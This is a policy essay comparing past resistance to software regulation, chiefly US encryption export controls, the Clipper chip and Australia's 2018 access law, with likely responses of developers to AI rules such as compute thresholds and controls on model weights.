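# What past technical resistance to technology law predicts for compliance with AI rules

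## Resistance, compliance and the AI rules at issue

Since the 1990s governments have tried to limit what software people may write, publish, sell abroad or run, including encryption programs, tools that break copy protection, design files for guns and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some programmers and companies obeyed the rules. Others challenged them in court, found ways around them, stopped offering the product or lobbied politicians to change them. AI developers now face the same choices, and anyone drafting an AI rule would like to predict which they will make. Most of the available evidence is past behaviour, which needs careful interpretation because the earlier technologies differ from AI and from one another.

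### Five responses to a rule

Evasion means doing what a rule forbids, or achieving the same result in a way the rule does not cover. Smuggling is an example of the first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia AI chips under false shipping papers. The US Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025. The file-sharing programs of the early 2000s instead avoided the usual means of enforcing copyright. Copyright owners had long enforced their rights against intermediaries, the firms that distribution depended on, because suing a few firms is cheaper than suing millions of listeners. Wu (2003) explains in *When Code Isn't Law* that programmers designed the new networks so that listeners traded songs directly, without a distributor.

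Litigation means challenging the rule in court. Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that suits under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution, helped to weaken American export limits on encryption. Compliance means obeying the rule. Under those same limits, US companies shipped versions of their software with weaker encryption to foreign customers, according to the essay *Restricting dangerous research*. Withdrawal means obeying by removing a product or feature from the place or the people the rule covers. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off two models for every user in the world after the US Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before supplying them to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly separate foreign users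 from American ones. Lobbying means trying to change the rule through politics. A month after the Anthropic order, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending freely downloadable models, following reports that the US government might restrict the Chinese ones.

Wu's explanation of why people choose one response to a law over another starts with the law's expected cost to them, which is roughly the chance of detection times the penalty. If the fine is $10,000 and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected cost is $1,000. Lobbyists who persuade a legislature to halve the fine reduce that to $500, and so does a programmer who halves the chance of detection. But lobbying takes organisation and money, while a lone programmer can write code, provided the law has a specific weak point to exploit. Wu therefore expected code to appeal most to individuals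 and to large, disorganised groups with little political influence. Litigation doesn't fit this account neatly, because a single plaintiff can bring a case that removes the penalty for everyone.

A single community often does several of these things at once. When the Supreme Court upheld longer copyright terms in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* in 2003, many internet activists wanted to appeal to Congress or even amend the Constitution, while others proposed writing "law-busting" code. The AI industry is also divided. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in the week of the July 2026 statement, OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models they keep on their own computers, were arguing the opposite case in Washington. The forecast that "developers will resist" is therefore too coarse to be very useful. By Wu's reasoning, a large laboratory with lawyers and lobbyists would mostly lobby, comply or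 withdraw, and evasion would come from people with less to lose and no say in the rules.

Methods of evasion have also changed. Looking back after twenty years, Wu (2017), in *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, found that early internet entrepreneurs relied on concealment or foreign locations, while their more successful successors shaped regulated conduct to look like unregulated conduct. Wu calls only the earlier methods "evasion" and the later one "avoidance", but both count as evasion in the broader sense used above. The later method probably deserves more attention when a rule contains a definition or a number.

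### What AI rules regulate

Older disputes about software depended on the distinction between source code, which people write and read, and object code, which is the same program translated for a machine to run. Programmers can more easily claim free-speech protection for source code because they use it to explain ideas to each other.

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign persons, including those working in the United States. US export law has a "published" exclusion, which exempts information and software already made public, with some exceptions, the best known being encryption. A company may therefore need a licence to send a program to one overseas customer, but not once it has posted the program publicly.

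People write comparatively little of an AI model by hand. During training, a computer adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and the final weights determine how the model behaves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code, so the old arguments about code and speech do not automatically apply to them.

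Enforcement depends most on where a model's weights are stored. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and retrain it, and Gomes stresses that they can do all this without continuing to depend on the developer. Once several thousand people have copies of the weights, nobody can recall them. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can cut off one customer or all of them, as Anthropic did.

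Lawmakers have targeted the release of model weights, the amount of computation used in training, and the level of ability that results. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Regulators measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability above which duties or limits apply.

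A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but can only tell whether it crosses an ability threshold by testing it afterwards, and the tests are imprecise. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3's hacking skill on 41 recent flaws in one piece of browser software, and it scored 32 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that an overall cyber score based on so few tasks has a wide margin of error. A legal line at 30 per cent would be hard to defend on that evidence. Compute is easier to measure, but it is a proxy for ability. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) object that developers can build equally capable copies of large models with far less compute, so a threshold in FLOP may miss what lawmakers care about.

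### Three tests of whether a rule held up

People who argue over whether a technology law "worked" often mean different things. They may mean that the rule stayed in force (legal survival), that the regulated parties obeyed it (compliance), or that the conduct it targeted became less common (effect).

Suppose a country bans the sale of a program that forges train tickets. The makers sue, but the courts uphold the ban, and every shop stops selling the program. Travellers then download it from a foreign site, and the railway counts as many forged tickets as before. The ban has survived in court and the shops have complied, but it has had no effect on forgery. Suppose instead that a court strikes down the ban after two years, by which time the only company able to write the program has gone into another business and forgery has almost stopped. In that case the ban has had its effect even though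 it did not survive in court.

Even when the targeted conduct really does fall, the rule may not have caused the fall. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer, 2014) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already dropped far below that level because the Soviet economy had collapsed, so Russia could comply without doing anything. Judging a rule's effect therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which is usually the hardest part to establish.

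The June 2026 order was meant to restrict only foreign persons. Anthropic complied fully by withdrawing the two models, which meant that Americans lost access too. A tally of compliance alone would leave out that loss.

### The comparison between cryptography and AI

Cryptography became the standard precedent for AI controls well before governments had any. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) compared the two technologies in an appendix of research questions. (One of the 26 authors was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic.) Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. The report said governments might therefore default to the controls they had once applied to cryptography, and warned that this "may well be a path we should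 avoid", or at least one to take very cautiously.

In the same report, Brundage and colleagues were doubtful about controls on the spread of AI code in general, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. They saw promise in what they called central access licensing, where customers use a capability at a central location under set terms and never receive the underlying code, much like today's hosted model. They also asked how such an arrangement would last once cheaper computing let more people build the same capability themselves, which is still the right question.

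One of the four similarities between AI and cryptography has weakened, and none of them concerns cost. Companies now train the largest models on huge clusters of specialised chips. The 2018 report described the start of this trend. The chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, and cryptography had nothing comparable.

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, focused on this difference when he compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear technology was expensive to enter and depended on materials that inspectors could track, whereas encryption was cheap to enter and offered no physical asset to control. He concluded that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. But he thinks parts of the nuclear model could fit if AI stays expensive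 and tied to identifiable hardware.

The current comparison is narrower than the 2018 one. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the encryption precedent to open-weight models because people can copy both encryption software and model weights at almost no cost. They see hosted models as a new case, because Cold War export controls covered machines and blueprints, while the June 2026 order covered access to a running service, which a government can shut off at a single company. On this view, the encryption precedent is a poor guide to hosted models, which seems right as far as the mechanics of enforcement go.

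They also state flatly that the encryption controls failed. Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users, perhaps the people security agencies worried about most, still got hold of it. Much of this disagreement disappears when we ask separately whether the controls lasted and whether they had any effect. They did not last, but they probably had a partial effect for some years.

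### How far past cases can support a forecast

Disputes in which people fought a law are remembered better than cases of quiet compliance, so they can show how resistance works but not how often it happens. Wu wrote in 2003, at the height of the file-sharing boom, that non-compliance had risen sharply in copyright, pornography, financial fraud and prescription drugs, yet the "vast majority of laws remains unaffected". He traced the success of file-sharing to two weaknesses of copyright, its dependence on a few distributors and the public's feeling that copying at home is harmless, and he expected few other laws to share them.

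*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and collected the cautions in them: no one can observe what would have happened without the rule, many lessons rest on a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. Seven cases are better evidence than one, but several involve the same country, constitution and even activists, so they are not independent.

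The most important factors in comparing AI with encryption are cost, copying and the number of producers. A capable programmer could write an encryption program alone. Training a leading AI model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States and China. Both technologies cost little to copy, but large AI models are expensive to run. Even at half a byte per number, Kimi K3's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, and running them takes far more than a home computer. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary consumer machines, so they are much more like encryption programs.

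Hatz's argument implies that analogies can still be useful. When a policy worked for one technology but would fail for another, we can learn from the difference if we can name the feature responsible. That favours conditional forecasts, with one pattern of behaviour expected if a rule depends on a few suppliers whose assets the government can reach, and another if thousands of people can make the technology at home.

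These conditions change, however. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, developers in 2026 could spend a few million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. The number of organisations releasing open-weight models has also grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones, according to research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). A rule that applies to a handful of companies when a model first appears may have to apply to many more three years later.

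## US export controls on encryption software

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For decades after the Second World War, the US government classed nearly all encryption as military equipment. Americans could write, sell and use it at any strength at home, but they needed a State Department licence to send it abroad. The government eased the rule in stages during the 1990s and gave up most of it in January 2000. Large companies mostly obeyed the controls, so it is incomplete to call them a failure, as Woodward and Rogoyski and others do.

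### How the control worked

The State Department's Munitions List covered encryption as well as tanks, body armour and radar. The encryption entry, which Judge Charles Richey (1996) quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". That wording describes both an army's cipher program and a shop's program for encrypting card numbers.

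*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes the State Department's licensing procedure. An exporter had to name the final customer, which was awkward for a firm that sold through dealers. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would spend on buying a major computer system. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product in another country. The Commerce Department had a less strict system for "dual-use" goods (those with civilian and military uses), and it took foreign supply into account. Software companies therefore wanted the State Department to transfer control of their products to Commerce.

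In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advised on encryption licences, reached a deal with the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA methods would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, while a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An eavesdropper can try the values one after another and will, on average, find the right one halfway through. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ (roughly 3 × 10²⁶) times as long as trying every 40-bit key, so a machine that could try all the 40-bit keys in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try all the 128-bit keys.

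Diffie and Landau estimate that a single personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. They doubt that the 40-bit export limit pleased anyone. A month of secrecy was too short to protect product plans or personnel records. The NSA, for its part, had to decide within a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message was worth recording, and even weak encryption would have interfered with this sorting if a few per cent of the world's traffic had used it.

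Outsiders soon showed publicly how weak the permitted keys were. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find a 40-bit key used by the export version of the Netscape browser. The search took eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to find, but volunteers who pooled thousands of computers over the internet found one that June, after 96 days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found another in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

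Meanwhile, the government was raising the limit, but more slowly than computers were improving. On 30 December 1996 it moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (1996) set out the terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to work on "key recovery", a form of key escrow that would let officials unlock users' messages. They had to show progress every six months to renew this permission.

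Moving encryption export controls to the Commerce Department changed less than companies had hoped. The State Department's licensing staff moved too, according to Diffie and Landau, and the Bureau of Export Administration described the rule as maintaining "a continuity of controls". President Clinton ordered Commerce, for encryption alone, to disregard whether foreign products were available. The rule also withheld from encryption software the exclusion for published material, so posting a program on an open website still counted as exporting it, although printing the same program in a book did not.

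In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's demonstration, the government let companies export 56-bit encryption products more freely, without having to promise key recovery, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit encryption.

### PGP and the printed source code

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. After its release in June 1991, Americans posted it on bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people in other countries soon had copies, though nobody had asked for a licence. Federal investigators opened a criminal inquiry in 1993, and a grand jury in San Jose heard evidence. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone or giving a reason.

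Diffie and Landau suspect that the government decided not to prosecute Zimmermann partly because MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The book used a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government had not tried to stop its publication. A prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why the program was a munition on a disk when the same code in a book was free speech. A more ordinary difficulty was that other people had posted PGP online, so it was unclear whether Zimmermann had exported anything.

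In 1997 the company that Zimmermann had founded to sell PGP deliberately used the same gap by printing the source code of version 5.0 in a set of books of more than 6,000 pages, which anyone could legally take abroad. Volunteers in Europe, led by Ståle Schumacher in Norway, scanned and corrected the pages and released a working international edition. The government had foreseen this kind of evasion. Its 1996 rule reserved the option of controlling scannable code on paper, but the government never used that option.

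Compliance varied among people who gave their software away. Diffie and Landau report that it was low among those who published source code online and that most researchers ignored the law. But some open-source programmers, who publish their code for others to use and change, were more careful. When Reuters (1997) reported in *Encryption rules rejected* that a judge had ruled against the controls, someone forwarded the story to the mailing list for Linux, the open-source operating system, hoping that its core might soon include encryption. This implies that the developers had been keeping encryption out.

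### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three people sued, and all three cases turned partly on the difference between paper and electronic copies.

In February 1994, an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several strong encryption methods. The department replied that he could export it freely. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classed the disk as a "defense article". He lost two appeals within the department and sued in September 1995.

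Richey rejected the suit in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List, and that controlling the disk did not violate the First Amendment because the rule was neutral about the content of speech. Karn appealed, but encryption controls moved to Commerce, under new rules, before the appeals court decided. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the effect of the new rules. Commerce also refused to free the disk from controls. In February 1999 a new judge granted a hearing and let Karn's lawyers demand evidence from the government, as Karn (1999) announced in *Good news in my crypto case*. The January 2000 rule then allowed the export, and Karn agreed to let the case end. "For all practical purposes I got everything I wanted," Karn (2000) wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case*,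 though he admitted that winning in court would have been more satisfying.

Daniel Bernstein brought a broader challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export it. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that he needed official permission before publishing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the government had just announced the transfer of encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to add Commerce to his suit. In August 1997 Patel ruled against the new regulations too. She ordered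 the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or other users and publishers of his program, then suspended the order while the government appealed.

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Popular accounts often end with this ruling and treat it as a final victory for free speech. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Global Freedom of Expression, 1999), a short summary from a Columbia University project, covers nothing after the ruling.

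The ruling lasted less than five months. The Justice Department asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges, and on 30 September the court agreed. The order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* withdrew the panel's opinion, so it no longer binds any court. The rehearing never took place. The government issued its January 2000 rule first, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

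Bernstein argued that even the new rule was too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, promised that officials would not enforce several parts of it. For instance, officials did not want researchers at conferences to send an e-mail every time they changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rule was constitutional, because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of prosecution. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to return to court if officials changed their minds.

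Peter Junger taught computer law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. He also worried that US export rules might stop him admitting foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him the rules covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but he might need a licence to export an electronic copy.

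Junger lost in the trial court and then won on appeal in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. He did not strike down the controls. He wrote that national security could still justify restricting protected speech, and that the trial court should reconsider Junger's claims under the January rule. Later courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends to code in general. In 2026 Krause, writing for another federal appeals court, denied First Amendment protection to code with no expressive use.

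None of the three cases left a standing appeals court ruling that the controls were unconstitutional. The plaintiffs still got most of what they wanted, because the government twice rewrote its rules while they were in court. The 1996 rewrite mostly moved the same controls to another department, but the 2000 rewrite loosened them substantially. Diffie and Landau think officials were relieved that this also kept the constitutional question from reaching the Supreme Court.

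### The companies that obeyed

Compliance with the export controls is written about far less than PGP or the lawsuits, but it affected many more people. In the second half of the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft made two versions of their browsers, one with 128-bit keys for the United States and Canada and one with 40-bit keys for most other customers. Microsoft also shipped Windows with weaker encryption abroad. Americans had to confirm where they lived before downloading the strong version of a browser, and many ended up with the weak one because it was easier to get.

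Other companies sold a single weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau explain that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Encryption works best when engineers build it in from the beginning, and two versions that must communicate with each other cost more to make. Selling a stronger version at home would also have shown foreign customers that they were getting a weaker product.

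The export rule therefore weakened encryption inside the United States, even though people there could use it freely. Diffie and Landau believe that this became at least half the rule's purpose. By their account, nobody seriously tried to get Congress to restrict encryption at home, and export control achieved much of the same effect without a vote.

The pattern fits Wu's account of who writes code to get around a law. Microsoft had sales and government customers to protect, and lobbyists in Washington, while a volunteer in Norway with a scanner had none of these.

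### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption outlasted the rule that required it. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website's server first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s the designers of the standard for these connections included "export" options so that strong American software could still communicate with the weak versions sold abroad. Those options used 40-bit keys for the messages and 512-bit keys for the initial exchange. The exchange relied on public-key methods, which need much longer keys for the same security, so 512 bits is also weak. Almost nobody needed the export options after 2000, but many servers kept accepting them.

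In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at the French computing institute INRIA and Microsoft Research disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could force them to use a 512-bit export key, break the key and read the traffic. Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Scans at the time found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still supported export keys. The attack worked only if the visitor's browser had a bug that let it accept an export key, but Apple's Safari and the standard Android browser both had one.

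That May, a group that included some of the same researchers published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of exchanging keys. It exploited a flaw in the standard itself, so it could work even against correctly written browsers. About 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of them used the same 512-bit prime number, and after a week of computing on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

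The percentages count servers that were open to attack and don't measure how many people attackers spied on. Server operators share the blame, since they could have switched off the old options at any time after 2000. But the options existed only because of the export rule, and the people at risk fifteen years later included the Americans the rule was supposed to protect.

### The 2000 rule and its relaxation

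The January 2000 rule stopped using key length as the main test. After a one-time technical review, companies could sell retail encryption products of any strength to almost any customer abroad. They still needed a licence to sell many other products to foreign governments.

Publicly available source code needed no review. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) required programmers only to send the bureau the code's web address or a copy by the time they posted it. They could do this by e-mail, and the requirement applied only to the first export, so people who later downloaded and used the code did not have to notify the government. The rule still prohibited knowingly sending the code to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, but posting it on a public website did not by itself count as knowing that someone there would download it.

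The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that e-mailing a notice would take five minutes. A programmer who sent one could publish immediately, without waiting for approval or finding out who the users were. Complying took so little effort that evasion was not worth even a tiny chance of prosecution, and a cautious employer could insist on the notice without delaying publication.

In March 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring e-mail notices for most public source code. It kept the requirement for "non-standard" cryptography, which, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, generally means unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. The department expected its package of changes to cut the number of e-mail notices by 80 per cent, according to an analysis on JD Supra. This is indirect evidence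 of compliance, since it implies that people had been sending the notices, but it doesn't show how many programmers did not send them.

It is also unclear what the notices achieved. Diffie and Landau pointed out that the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway, and thought that even requiring notice might be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rule was easy to obey largely because it was no longer meant to keep public code inside the country.

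### Why the controls ended

One explanation is that code can be copied, so no limit on exporting it can last. PGP is an obvious example. While the government was refusing to allow the export of Karn's disk, the same code had been on foreign websites for years. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) wrote that several studies had found hundreds of encryption products designed and sold outside the United States. Open-source software was even harder to control, because it often had no single manufacturer that officials could hold responsible. If an American open-source program was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could read the code and add it.

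The dates are a problem for this explanation, because people outside the United States had PGP in 1991 but the controls lasted until 2000. For most of that time, copying made little difference to the software that came with an ordinary computer, because the few companies that decided what went into it obeyed the controls. Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption both at home and abroad, and judge that it worked for forty of its fifty years. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and they describe the paper in its introduction as the outcome of seven years' work to improve conditions for Sun's development and marketing. As opponents, they had no reason to overpraise the controls, but they did have a reason to stress the harm the controls caused.

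The other explanation is that the controls delayed mass-market encryption for years and ended mainly because they were costing American companies business. The delay is easy to show for browsers. The controls limited most foreign users to 40-bit keys from the first commercial browsers in the mid-1990s until about 2000, although 128-bit encryption was already on sale in America. It is much harder to say how many more messages people would have encrypted without the rule, because there were other obstacles. Patents on public-key methods were a "major barrier" to most people and companies for two decades, according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher, and the earliest of them expired only in 1997. Diffie and Landau also mention the expense of building encryption into a communications system, most of which is wasted unless nearly everyone else uses it too.

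Commercial pressure fits the timing of the repeal better than copying does. In 1996 a National Research Council panel that included many former officials recommended looser controls, but the Clinton administration did not visibly respond. That year members of Congress began introducing bills to free encryption exports, but they had far too few votes to override a veto. By 1999 one such bill had passed five committees and was headed for the House floor. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which kept Congress from permanently taking the decision away from the administration. Gore was running for president, and Diffie and Landau note that his campaign needed Silicon Valley's support.

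Foreign competition then led the United States to loosen its rules further, though Clinton had told officials less than four years earlier to ignore foreign products. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised that if the European Union freed its encryption trade, the United States would keep American exporters from being at a disadvantage. The EU did so in June. On 17 July the administration announced matching terms for exports to the EU and eight other countries, and the Bureau put them into force that autumn.

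The courts, European governments and the US military influenced the decision along with business. The Ninth Circuit panel had ruled against the government four months before Gore's announcement, so officials had reason to fear losing in court. European governments had learned of ECHELON, an American-led interception network that many suspected was used for commercial spying, and became less willing to copy American restrictions. The US military wanted to buy cheap commercial software with strong encryption, but companies would not build that encryption into products they couldn't export.

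On balance, the record suggests that the controls delayed strong encryption, at least in the software most people used, and that commercial pressure then led to their repeal. Determined individuals could get around the controls by copying software, and copying probably also contributed indirectly to the repeal. From the mid-1990s, businesses were adopting open-source operating systems, and some companies profited from maintaining them. Foreign programmers could add strong encryption to these systems despite the US controls, so American companies that complied were increasingly selling weaker products than competitors the controls didn't cover.

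## The Clipper chip and later demands for access to encrypted data

In 1993, while export limits were keeping strong encryption out of products sold abroad, the US government offered companies a strong cipher with a built-in way for police to listen. This is called key escrow, because a third party holds a copy of the user's key. Companies could refuse, and most did. Australia and Britain later passed laws that can compel a company to build in access.

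### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clipper plan began in 1992, when AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that sat between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, a standard cipher with 56-bit keys. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, a young AT&T researcher at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the original boxes. The new version contained the Clipper chip, which the White House announced on 16 April 1993.

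Clipper used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack, whose 80-bit keys gave it 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many possible keys as DES. At the factory, each chip received a serial number and a permanent secret "unit key". The government split a copy of the unit key into two parts and gave one to each of two agencies. EPIC, a privacy group, lists them as the Treasury and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To rebuild the key, officials compared the parts bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. For example, 0110 and 1101 make 1011. One part alone reveals nothing about the key, because the missing part could combine with it to make any key.

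When two Clipper phones started a secure call, they set up a "session key" for that call only. The chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number calculated from other data so the receiver can detect a false or damaged block. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that was the same in every Clipper chip and that the police also had.

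Police with a wiretap order would record the call and unlock the access field with the family key to get the chip's serial number. They would take that number and the court's authorisation to the two agencies, which each held part of the unit key. With both parts, they could rebuild the unit key, recover the session key, and hear both sides of the conversation.

### A voluntary standard

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called Clipper a "voluntary program", and the government had little power to make it mandatory. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), even federal agencies could decline to use the standard. The Congressional Research Service argued that requiring the chip outside federal computer systems would take new legislation.

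The administration therefore tried to create a market by buying the devices itself. In February 1993, FBI Director Sessions (1993) sent the White House a plan to buy 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each, probably with assets seized from criminals. A large first order gave AT&T a reason to cooperate. The National Research Council explains that officials also hoped a good escrowed product would reduce demand for products without escrow. Companies had another incentive, because they could expect to sell escrowed encryption abroad at a strength the government otherwise refused to license.

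### Blaze's finding and the market's refusal

In 1994 Blaze found a weakness in the access field, using a card with a closely related chip that the NSA had given him. Clipper chips would not decrypt a call until they had received a valid field. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key inside the field. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A computer could therefore try made-up fields until one passed, which Blaze calls "a very low barrier even in 1993". A device that sent such a field could hold encrypted calls with ordinary Clipper phones, and the police would recover nothing from the field.

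The *New York Times* put the finding on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow still met its basic design objective and was the only technology that combined very secure calls with lawful wiretaps. The flaw would have mattered more if Clipper had been compulsory, but people who wanted to avoid escrow could buy a different phone instead of tampering with one.

By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 telephone security devices in four models, two of which had no Clipper chip, according to the National Research Council. The model that used only Clipper went mainly to the US government. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device* that the government became the only major customer for the devices, and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. No other company made a full product based on Clipper.

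Public opinion was also hostile. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in early 1994, 80 per cent opposed Clipper after hearing it described. McCandlish of the Electronic Frontier Foundation quickly circulated the result online. But answers about an unfamiliar device depend heavily on how the pollster describes it, so the sales figures are better evidence.

Opponents had predicted the poor sales. According to the *Time* article that reported the poll, reproduced in *Quote of the day* (Huffman, 2008), they argued that neither criminals nor foreign customers would use a phone to which the government held the keys. Cryptographers added that the store of keys would be a tempting target for thieves and that nobody outside the government could properly examine a secret cipher. Blaze gives at least as much weight to cost. By the 1990s software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, while Clipper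 required buyers to pay for special hardware. He thinks his paper may have hastened the end of key escrow, but that key escrow would have failed anyway.

It is hard to show that the police lost much. Blaze cites the federal government's count for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had found other ways to get it, since a readable copy of a message usually exists on some computer they can search. The count leaves out any wiretap that police didn't request because they expected encryption to defeat it, and it predates the spread of strong encryption in ordinary messaging apps.

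### Australia's 2018 law

Many of those apps use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the company that runs the service cannot read the messages even if it receives a warrant. Australia's parliament responded in December 2018 with the Assistance and Access Act, which created three ways to obtain a company's help. Agencies can ask for voluntary assistance, or they can issue a technical assistance notice, which compels a company to do something it can already do. If the communications minister agrees, the Attorney-General can also issue a technical capability notice, which can require a company to build something new. The Department of Home Affairs stresses that agencies still need a warrant to read anyone's messages.

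Mike Burgess, head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, said the agency used the law within ten days of its passage (iTnews, *ASIO boss Burgess says crypto busting laws used within 10 days*). Gizmodo Australia also quoted him as saying the powers "helped ASIO prevent a real risk of injury to Australians", but the quoted remarks don't include enough detail for outsiders to check the claim.

The published figures suggest that agencies have rarely used compulsion. They made 25 voluntary requests in the first year, according to iTnews' *ASIO chief hits out at 'obstructive' tech companies*. iTnews' *NSW Police issues first coercive notice under encryption-busting powers* reports that police in New South Wales issued the first compulsory notice in 2020–21, during a murder investigation. The federal police issued two more in 2023–24. InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical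 assistance* reports that no agency had by then obtained a capability notice, the power that had most alarmed the industry.

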